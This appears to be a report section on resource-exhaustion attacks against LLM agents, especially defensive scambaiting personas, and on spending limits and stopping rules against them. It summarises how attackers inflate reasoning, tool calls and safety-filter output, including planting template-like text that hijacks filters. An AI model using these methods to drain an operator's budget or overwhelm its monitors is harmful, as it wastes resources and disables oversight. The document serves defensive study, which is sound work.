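*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can find effective prompts just by measuring the length of the replies. Its program starts with random 20-token prompts, sends them to the model and generates new candidates similar to those that produced the longest replies. To keep the search manageable, the program varies a short list of numbers and converts them into words, instead of trying words directly.

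Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and capped every reply at 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, a search using 10,000 tokens was enough to reach that cap. This is surprisingly few, since three full-length replies would use more. Perhaps odd strings of words often produce long replies even with little searching. The other models needed up to 100,000 tokens, and the most expensive search in the paper's examples cost 44 cents.

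An adversary may not need a search. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary-looking instructions to carry out impractical, meaningless tasks consistently produced excessive output from a wide range of models. *BenchOverflow* found pronounced effects with nine kinds of plain request on nine models. Differences between models may explain the contrast with 2024. Li and colleagues failed to attack older models such as Llama 2, which they say could not write long enough replies.

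The obvious protection is to limit the length of each reply. Li and colleagues tested this on a small server with four graphics cards, sending it ten attack prompts a minute. Without a strict limit, the server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. It still slowed down significantly with a limit of 256 tokens, but remained stable with a limit of 128.

They dismiss the 128-token limit as unrealistic because it would spoil the service for ordinary users, but a defensive agent doesn't have that problem. The defender's messages averaged about 40 tokens in the email deployment, so a limit of 128 would rarely have cut one short. A long reply from a persona like Margaret would be a detection cue anyway.

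### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The scammer never sees these steps, but the operator pays for them as output. Margaret's ten-word reply may therefore follow 10,000 tokens of reasoning, even if the operator has instructed the model to keep her messages short.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested OverThink in a chat-like setting. The tasks involved no retrieved documents, so the researchers put the decoy puzzle in the user's own message. Average output rose by a factor of 1.5 to 34, depending on the model and the task set. The model has no obvious reason to stop early, because the puzzle looks like part of the job. However, safety models that read the whole exchange often flagged this attack.

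*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses self-doubt instead of a puzzle. It puts a 20-token prefix before a question, chosen so that the model begins its answer with a short phrase expressing doubt or a change of plan. The search for the prefix also aims to keep the model attending to that phrase whenever it writes a word such as "wait", which often begins a new line of reasoning. Finally, it aims to keep the model uncertain about the next word, since models normally become more confident as they approach an answer.

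The results varied greatly between models. The table shows average output on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Tokens without attack | With access to internals | Without access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 424 | 13,346 (31.5×) | 7,847 (18.5×) |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 (3.3×) | 3,150 (3.2×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 (7.8×) | 1,183 (4.7×) |

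The headline figure of 31.5 thus comes from the smallest of the three models. The version without access to internals also can't be run through a chat window alone, because it scores each candidate prefix by the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, and a scammer sees only the finished message.

The most effective instruction to reason briefly cut the small model's output from 13,346 to 5,088 tokens, still 12 times the normal amount. *PD3F*, a defence meant to end runaway output, left 6,698 tokens.

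A hard limit on reasoning is more dependable, but it can leave the agent with nothing to send. Under attack, the small model's accuracy fell from 99 to 70 per cent, mainly because it often reached the limit before giving an answer. The operator could have the software send a stock reply when this happens, or use a model that does not reason at length, since small talk about lost glasses requires little reasoning. Working out what a scammer wants may require more.

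### Tool calls

A limit on each reply works less well when the model can use tools, such as a web search or a file download. After each call, the model reads the result and writes again, with a fresh allowance. If M is the limit per reply and an attack causes n tool calls, the model can write up to about

n × M

tokens. In the tests for *Beyond Max Tokens*, M was 16,384, so six calls allowed about 98,000.

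The attacker in that study controls a tool server that the agent already uses. The server requests lengthy filler in a series of calls and returns the real result only at the end. Each response looks like progress in a legitimate procedure, so the agent continues and usually completes the user's task. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of tasks, average output rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens, while the success rate fell only from 98.1 to 96.2 per cent. Monitoring models flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, presumably because nothing in them looked harmful. *OTora* also inflates an agent's reasoning and tool use while keeping its answers correct.

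All of these runs took place in a simulator. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, the program that runs many of the agents on Moltbook, using commercial models and real billing. The attack came as a "skill", a package of instructions and code that a user installs to give the agent a new ability.

Amplification was much lower. Total input rose by a factor of 4.3 to 16.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 to 5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 2.7 to 2.9 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Unlike the agents in the simulator, these could run code, and Gemini and DeepSeek wrote short scripts to produce the filler. In the strongest attack, Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens but read 218,697, because it reread the growing history at every step. About nine tenths of that input came from the cache, so the bill would have risen by less than the factor of 14.8 that Dong and colleagues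 calculated from undiscounted prices.

An operator can limit the number of tool calls and the total tokens per conversation. Such limits reduced the damage in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but the attack tended to use up whatever they allowed. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) and *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) propose more specific defences for agents with tools.

Tools can also exhaust memory and disk space, even if the token bill stays small. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentDoS, a program that looks for such weaknesses. It searches an agent's source code for operations that store data, then writes and refines chat messages that trigger them. The study found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

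The flaws differ in how long the agent keeps the data. One agent loaded a file into memory each time it was requested, even if it was the same large file, so a single message could exhaust the memory. Another kept its whole chat history in memory until the session ended. A third limited each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 megabytes, but never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk over many sessions.

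These agents usually ran on the minimum hardware their developers specified, or on 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if they specified none. Larger servers would take longer to exhaust. Luo and colleagues also describe an agent that stored its model's plain-text replies at only about two kilobytes each, so filling the disk would have taken more than 24 hours of continuous messages.

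### Safety filters

A defensive agent may use a second model to check incoming messages for prompt injection and outgoing messages for private details. This second model has to process hostile text and may generate reasoning about it before every reply.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks such filters with text that resembles a safety assessment. The text adds risk categories and evidence to weigh, which the filter tends to adopt as part of its own procedure. Once the filter has written a few headings, it pays more attention to them and writes more in the same pattern. Its uncertainty about the next token falls to half the normal level, which suggests that it is following a template and no longer weighing the evidence.

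Six older attacks, including Engorgio, Crabs, OverThink and ThinkTrap, lengthened the reasoning of a filter running on Claude 3.5 Haiku by only 11 to 20 per cent, although the researchers could reproduce two of them only partly. A filter treats a decoy puzzle as material to inspect, so it is unlikely to solve it. The new attack made the same filter's reasoning 27.7 times as long. Across eight models, the factor ranged from 13 to 63.

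A fixed time limit can stop the filter before it reaches a verdict. The researchers tested this by giving a web agent ten shopping tasks and a filter limited to 30 seconds. When the software let unchecked actions through, the agent completed a purchase without a proper safety check. When the software blocked them, 34 of 55 actions failed and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without the attack.

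If the filter runs out of time, a persona allows a third option that a shopping agent does not. The software can discard the model's reply and have Margaret say someone is at the door. This adds no work and gives the scammer no sign that anything went wrong, at least the first few times.

Filters that give only a short verdict seem much safer. One tested filter, ShieldAgent, had been trained to write about 170 tokens per check. The researchers lengthened its output 18-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which a scammer cannot do by sending text. Their results do not clearly support their argument that more capable filters are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. In the web test, token use rose by a factor of 39 with GPT-4o-mini but only 4.5 with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

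### Comparing the amplification factors

The table lists the recent attacks with the access each one needs and the baseline for its figures.

| Attack | Tested on | What the attacker needs | Effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkTrap* | Eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 | To send prompts and see the length of replies | Replies reach the 4,096-token limit | No normal reply, only the limit |
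| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large | Control of a tool server | 65–658 times the output tokens | Same task with an honest server |
| *Clawdrain* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash | An installed skill | 2.7–16.4 times the input tokens | Ordinary request to the same agent |
| *From Shield to Target* | Eight models used as filters | To plant text that the agent reads | 13–63 times the reasoning, in characters | Harmless text of the same length |
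| AgentDoS, by Luo and colleagues | 20 agents running on GPT-4.1 | To send chat messages | 36 flaws that exhaust memory or disk | No factor given |
| *Chatter Attack* | Three open-weight reasoning models | Internals, or token probabilities | Up to 31.5 times the output tokens, or 18.5 | Same question without the prefix |

These figures cannot be compared directly because they measure different things against different baselines. For example, the range of 65 to 658 in *Beyond Max Tokens* mostly reflects differences in how much the models wrote without the attack. Under attack, every model averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task. Mistral Large has the highest factor because it normally wrote only 87 tokens on one set of tasks, while Seed-32B has the lowest because it normally wrote 1,298.

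Zhang and colleagues' two categories also help explain which defences work. Both tool attacks are overthinking, since the agent is still pursuing its task, and the main protection is a limit on total work. The attack on filters can start as overthinking and turn into drift, with the same headings repeated more than ten times. The survey counts ThinkTrap as overthinking, but Li and colleagues describe models caught in endless loops, so it could belong in either category. A detector that looked for repeated four-token sequences gave their server little protection, because the long replies repeated ideas more than exact wording. AgentDoS fits neither category because it does not depend on how much the model writes.

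An attack that multiplies a defensive agent's output raises its bill by a smaller factor. Suppose an adversary gets Margaret's model to produce 13,000 tokens of reasoning before each 40-token reply, about the average that Miao and colleagues achieved with the small model. Her output rises by a factor of more than 300, but her bill rises much less because most of her normal cost comes from rereading the conversation. The next table uses the 100-turn conversation from the previous section, with input at 0.60 dollars per million tokens and output at 2.15 dollars per million, the output price Li and colleagues list for DeepSeek R1.

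| Reasoning per reply | Cost of 100 turns in dollars | Amplification of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| 13,000 tokens | 3.50 | 5.0 |

This assumes no caching and that the software discards the reasoning after each reply. Caching would lower the normal bill and raise the amplification. A limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens would keep the increase to about 30 per cent.

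### What a scammer can do through a chat window

None of these studies tested a scambaiting agent, so the conclusions here are inferred from attacks on other systems. A scammer who can only send messages cannot replace a tool server or install a skill, and so cannot use the attacks in *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain* as published. These attacks include those with the highest factors in the comparison.

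He would also struggle to find an effective prompt by testing candidates on Margaret. ThinkTrap relies on the length of each reply, and hers are always short. The time she takes to answer could in principle reveal how much work a message caused, but the delays that make her look human obscure this.

He could instead search for a prompt on a model of his own and send her the result. In Li and colleagues' tests, prompts found for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, though they worked better on models trained on the same set of examples, so the scammer would have to guess which model Margaret runs on. Her system prompt and the earlier conversation would also surround his text, whereas Li and colleagues sent their prompts alone. Software can also easily detect a string of unrelated words in the middle of a phone scam.

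Attacks written in ordinary language are the more realistic threat, because anyone can send a decoy puzzle or a tedious task. A limit on visible output will not stop the model from reasoning about it. An agent that runs on a reasoning model with no limit on its reasoning is vulnerable from the first message.

It is less clear how well a scammer could attack the filter. In one test, *From Shield to Target* placed the hostile text in different parts of a system of cooperating agents. Text in the user's instructions multiplied the filter's token use by only 1.6 on average, compared with 7.2 for messages between agents and 9.7 for tool output. A scammer's message arrives where a user's instructions normally would, which suggests a small effect, but a defensive agent's filter examines that message closely as untrusted material, so the actual effect may be closer to the higher figures.

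Pictures, recordings and links give the scammer more ways to increase the work each message causes. Zhang and colleagues describe altered images that make a model write extremely long descriptions or fall into a loop, and note that researchers have not fully explored the risks of audio and video. CHATTERBOX limited its descriptions to two sentences, which helps if the software enforces the limit but may not if the limit is only an instruction to the model. The software also has to download and store each file before any model processes it, and several of the flaws Luo and colleagues found arise at that stage.

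Apate's agents follow phishing links, so a scammer can decide what they read by editing his own web page. Depending on how the agents process such pages, this could give him the kind of access that OverThink and the attack on filters assume, without compromising anything.

When many personas share one filter or server, a message to one can also affect the others. In the test with cooperating agents, one hostile message occupied the shared filter for more than 12 minutes, and other agents had to wait about two minutes. Nobody would notice that delay in a text chat, but it would end a telephone call. If several personas went silent at the same moment, a scammer talking to more than one of them would also have a new cue that they were automated.

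## Spending limits and stopping rules

An adversary can send a defensive agent any amount of text, but the operator controls how much of it reaches a model and how long the model works on it. The software can save money before the model reads a message, while the model writes a reply, and when deciding whether to have it write another.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, guidance from a software security non-profit, lists 15 measures for applications built on language models. Those most relevant to cost are limits on input size, quotas for each source of requests, timeouts, limits on queued and total actions, monitoring for unusual consumption, and a design that keeps the application partly working under heavy load. Several others are meant to stop attackers from copying the model. The entry gives no figures, so each operator has to choose its own.

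The 2026 edition moved this risk from tenth to sixth place, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It warns that counting requests is no longer enough, because attackers can make a single request very expensive. It calls for spending caps, controls that count tokens, and circuit breakers that halt an agent.

### Before the model reads a message

The simplest limits apply to each counterpart, such as a maximum message length and a maximum number of replies per day. Scammers' emails averaged 632 characters in the deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, so a limit of 4,000 characters would leave most of them whole. The software can shorten any longer messages before passing them to the model. Ignoring the excess is also in character for a persona, since few people would read ten pages of chat.

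These limits help much less against an adversary with a thousand accounts, because each account gets its own allowance. The software can give one shared allowance to accounts that use the same phone number, payment details or wording. But unrelated scammers often copy the same scripts, so grouping by wording would sometimes cut off a scammer who was about to name a bank account.

Defenders can also save money with a model cascade, in which the software answers each message with the cheapest option that can handle it. A scripted line can answer "Are you there?", a small model can make small talk, and the main model can take over when the scammer mentions money.

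A cascade saves less than one might expect from the number of cheap replies, because late replies cost the most. Suppose GPT OSS 20B writes the first 70 replies of the 100-turn conversation used in earlier examples, and Kimi K2.5 writes the last 30. Without caching, the input costs 37 cents instead of 69, so moving 70 per cent of the replies to a model almost nine times cheaper saves less than half of the input cost.

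Some designs need several model calls for each reply. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent against phone scams that makes three: one to choose a tactic, one to write the message and one to analyse the exchange. The paper estimates a cost of 10 to 30 cents per conversation. A scripted answer to a simple greeting would save all three calls.

### What the model writes and remembers

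*Bounded Autonomy* adds a useful precaution to limits on reply length and hidden reasoning. Before each call, its software uses the full input and the longest permitted reply to calculate the most the call could cost, then sets that amount aside. If the budget cannot cover it, the software does not make the call. The defence in *Persistent Billable State* adds up the cost after each call, so the last call can push spending over the limit.

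*Persistent Billable State* also shows how an attacker can exploit the conversation history. The attacker controls what a tool returns, such as pages from a document service the agent already uses, but cannot change the agent's task, instructions or budget. The attack consists of padding the results and encouraging the agent to request more. In one test, the service added 400 tokens of padding to its first result only, but each of the next three model calls still had about 404 extra input tokens. Agents that follow scammers' links are similarly exposed.

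Across 243 runs on six model families, the highest amplification factor was 14,293. This factor is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, so even harmless sessions score well above 1. The median for harmless GPT-4o sessions was about 36. When sessions on the same task were limited to four turns, two versions of the attack raised the bill by 19 to 31 per cent, and a third left it unchanged or lowered it. Longer sessions cost more. The 69 attack sessions with known prices averaged 82 cents and reached $3.40, while the nine harmless sessions, on a different task, cost at most 2.5 cents.

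Trimming the history reduces this cost. Keeping every padded result cost 21 to 36 per cent more than deleting or summarising old ones. Summarising worked better than deleting when tasks depended on earlier results. Of 12 such tasks, agents with summaries completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents whose software deleted the results completed only two with either provider.

Software wrote the summaries by fixed rules, without another model call. For Margaret, it could record facts such as her son's name, the excuses she has used and the accounts she has received. However, the test tasks involved adding and sorting, so they do not show how well a summary would preserve a persona.

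### Limits on tools and total spending

*Persistent Billable State* combines four limits. The table gives their medium settings and applies them to Margaret's 100-turn conversation on Kimi K2.5, without caching.

| What the software limits | Medium setting | Effect on Margaret |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 20,000 tokens per call and 50,000 per session | Stops her at turn 15, if the session limit counts all input |
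| Growth of the input between calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call's input | None, since her input grows by about 190 tokens per turn |
| Tool use | Five turns in a row, three calls per turn, 15 calls in all | None, if she uses no tools |
| Spending | 10 cents | Stops her at about turn 32 |

The combined limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks when they were replayed, and the growth limit triggered first in 40 of them. It wrongly triggered in only two of 1,050 harmless runs. In live tests, the defence intercepted 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

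Fixed limits did more harm to long legitimate tasks. The limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then applied this limit only when the retained text was also growing, which prevented all of these interruptions. The spending limit still stopped seven workflows.

In another test, agents with a fixed budget of 10 cents completed 13 of 24 tasks. Agents whose budget could rise to 13 and then 16 cents after verified progress completed 22. Nine of the fixed-budget tasks stopped with nine of their ten steps done. *Persistent Billable State* acknowledges that the larger budget alone could explain the difference, even if checking progress had no benefit.

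*Bounded Autonomy* divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single token budget, based on what harmless runs needed. The agent gets no new budget for retrying or renaming a subtask. If it runs out, it can draw up to three times per run on a recovery pool, which holds 10 per cent of the total budget and is never refilled.

The attacker in this study can manipulate tool results, documents and error messages, but not the software that tracks token use. The tests used 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service. When not under attack, agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76 per cent of tasks, with or without the defence. The next table shows the strongest version of each attack on the same model. Excess tokens are those used above the no-attack level.

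| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Reduction in excess tokens | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 96% | 3 points lower |
| Text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% | 14 points lower |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 30% | 5 points higher |

Some of the saving may come from tasks that the defence cut short. Across all attack strengths, agents completed 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with the recovery pool and 21 to 31 per cent without it.

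Neither study tested a live attacker who adapted to the defence. *Bounded Autonomy* used fixed attack texts. *Persistent Billable State* built seven sequences around its known thresholds and checked them offline. The limits stopped every sequence, at a cost of up to 10.5 cents each.

Both designs can release more money when software confirms that the agent has made progress. Scambaiting conversations offer few such checkpoints. Although a bank can confirm that an account exists, software can't confirm in advance that a scammer will send account details as promised.

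The operator also needs a total budget across all conversations. If the model normally costs 2.40 dollars a day, as CHATTERBOX's did, an alarm at 10 dollars would leave someone time to investigate before a hard stop at 25. But a shared hard stop lets one adversary silence every persona by using up the budget. OWASP advises keeping the system partly working, which suggests switching the suspicious conversations to scripts first and reserving some money for the others.

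Such safeguards seem uncommon in software that supplies tools to agents. *Persistent Billable State* examined the code of 95 randomly chosen projects and found a relevant limit in 17. Only one of those 17 projects limited cost. The agents themselves may be better protected. When the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of one widely used toolkit replied that the application running the agent should set the limits.

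### When another reply is worth its cost

Budgets limit the total loss, but the operator still has to decide which conversations to continue. Let q be the chance that the scammer will reveal a genuine account in the rest of the conversation, V the value of that account, and C the expected cost of the remaining replies. Stopping now brings no further gain or cost, while continuing brings qV − C on average. The agent should therefore continue while

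qV > C

To calculate C, the operator multiplies the cost of each future reply by the chance that the conversation will reach it, then adds the results. The operator leaves out money already spent, since stopping cannot recover it.

Satyam and colleagues make a similar calculation for their game but use the scammer's cost per turn, 5 points, instead of the defender's. They multiply it by 10.3 turns and subtract the resulting 51.5 points from the 150 that an account earns the defender. They also leave out conversations that never produce an account, which have a cost for the defender too.

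In the following invented examples, a genuine account is worth 150 dollars. Each reply costs one cent in tokens, plus 17 cents if a person reviews it.

| Conversation | Chance of a genuine account | Expected gain | Replies still expected | Cost with review | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New email scam | 30% | $45.00 | 6 | $1.08 | $0.06 |
| Email scam with no account after 40 messages | 1% | $1.50 | 15 | $2.70 | $0.15 |
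| Social-media scam after 20 messages | 4% | $6.00 | 30 | $5.40 | $0.30 |
| Program that has sent two false accounts | 0.1% | $0.15 | 25 | $4.50 | $0.25 |

If a person reviews every reply, the agent should continue only with the new email scam and the social-media scam. Without review, the old email scam is also worth continuing. The program is not worth answering in either case, and each further false account would cost another $6.67 if an analyst earning $20 an hour spent 20 minutes checking it.

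The rule can end a conversation too early if it is applied to all the remaining replies at once, because the agent could write a few more and then stop. Suppose that 0.8 percentage points of the old email scam's 1 per cent chance fall within the next three replies. Those replies cost 54 cents, including review, and bring 1.20 dollars on average, so the agent should write them and then stop.

An agent built to waste time can add a value for each minute it occupies a human scammer, but almost nothing for a program.

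Estimating q is the difficult part, because the agent cannot see how much the scammer trusts it. The operator can take similar past conversations that had reached the same point without producing an account, and count how many later produced one. This requires many past cases, and the estimate will be too high if scammers have since learned to recognise the agent.

### Why a single message limit fails

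Scammers in the email deployment revealed an account after about ten messages on average, whereas cryptocurrency addresses in CHATTERBOX's conversations appeared after a median of 74 messages. A limit of 20 messages might suit many email scams, but it would miss at least half of the cryptocurrency addresses, and probably most.

A limit of 150 messages would keep more of those addresses but let an unproductive email scammer continue far too long. If each side writes half the messages, the input costs about 41 cents for 150 messages, compared with 2 cents for 20. Reviewing every reply would cost $12.75 instead of $1.70.

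A long conversation can also be more promising than a new one. Suppose that 1,000 social-media conversations produce 30 addresses, half of them after message 74. If 150 conversations are still running at that point without having produced an address, each has a 10 per cent chance of producing one, compared with 3 per cent at the start. A fixed limit at message 74 would end these conversations just as their chances had improved.

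The operator therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds of scam and must update them as a conversation changes. For example, a friendly chat with no mention of money may become an investment scam after three weeks.

### Saving money without revealing the agent

Saving money can change an agent's behaviour in ways that an adversary notices. If a persona has answered promptly for a week and then disappears in the middle of a bank transfer, the scammer may wonder why. If ten personas all disappear after 50 messages, he has good evidence that they share a program. Switching to a cheaper model can also change a persona's punctuation, message length and how much it remembers.

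The operator can avoid some of these changes by keeping the same model for the visible replies and cutting back on hidden work, such as reasoning or generating extra candidate replies. If the software has to switch models, it could do so overnight, when a change of mood is easier to explain.

An adversary who learns a limit can stay just inside it. In one sequence constructed for *Persistent Billable State*, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per call, one token too few to trigger the growth limit. Another limit stopped the sequence at the third turn, but by then it had cost 10.3 cents, slightly more than the entire spending allowance. Repeating this in a thousand sessions could cost about 100 dollars, so a total budget is needed as well as limits per conversation.

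A scammer can also exploit the stopping rule by repeatedly promising an account. The operator can reduce this risk by giving little weight to promises and more to evidence that is hard to fake, such as an account that a bank has confirmed.

Random limits make the rule harder to learn. For example, once a conversation looks unpromising, the agent could have a 2 per cent chance of stopping after each reply. It would write about 50 more replies on average, and the adversary could not predict the last one. But only 55 per cent of these conversations would last another 30 replies, so the agent would lose almost half of the accounts that came after that. It should stop at random only when the expected gain is already close to the cost. Neither *Persistent Billable State* nor *Bounded Autonomy* tested random limits, and their effect on scammers is unknown.

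Slower replies save money without ending the conversation. In the earlier example of two programs answering each other every two minutes, a day's input cost the defender about 30 dollars. If Margaret waited two hours before each reply, she would write 12 replies a day, and the first day's input would cost about 2 cents. The saving shrinks as the conversation continues, and she may lose the caching discount because of the delay.

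CHATTERBOX used delays and sleeping hours with real scammers, but the researchers did not compare it with a version that answered immediately, so it is unclear how many scammers lost interest while waiting. Telephone agents can add little delay. Basta and colleagues estimate that their three model calls take 1.5 to 6 seconds per turn, and cite evidence that scammers tolerate pauses of 3 to 5 seconds.

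Excuses have been tested more, though mainly as a way to prolong conversations. ScamChatBot's failed payments and CHATTERBOX's broken uploads worked on at least some real scammers. Basta and colleagues simulated 300 phone scams in which victims could make excuses, such as that they were driving. At the Nash equilibrium they calculated, where neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, delaying tactics made up 12 to 29 per cent of the victim's mix of tactics, depending on the model.

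That result does not show that excuses conceal an agent, because the simulation left out the scammer's doubts about whether the victim was real. Both sides also knew the conversation would end after 50 turns, so the study could not test how a scammer reacts to an unexpected exit.

A good excuse for leaving fits the persona and needs no further explanation. Margaret might say her daughter has arrived and will help her with the bank tomorrow, then stop replying. Leaving without an excuse may be just as convincing, since real people often abandon conversations. The operator should vary these endings between personas.

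When Margaret leaves matters most just after the scammer names an account. If she leaves at once, he may suspect she wanted only the account and stop using it before the bank can trace the money. A few more scripted replies cost almost nothing and could give the bank time to act.
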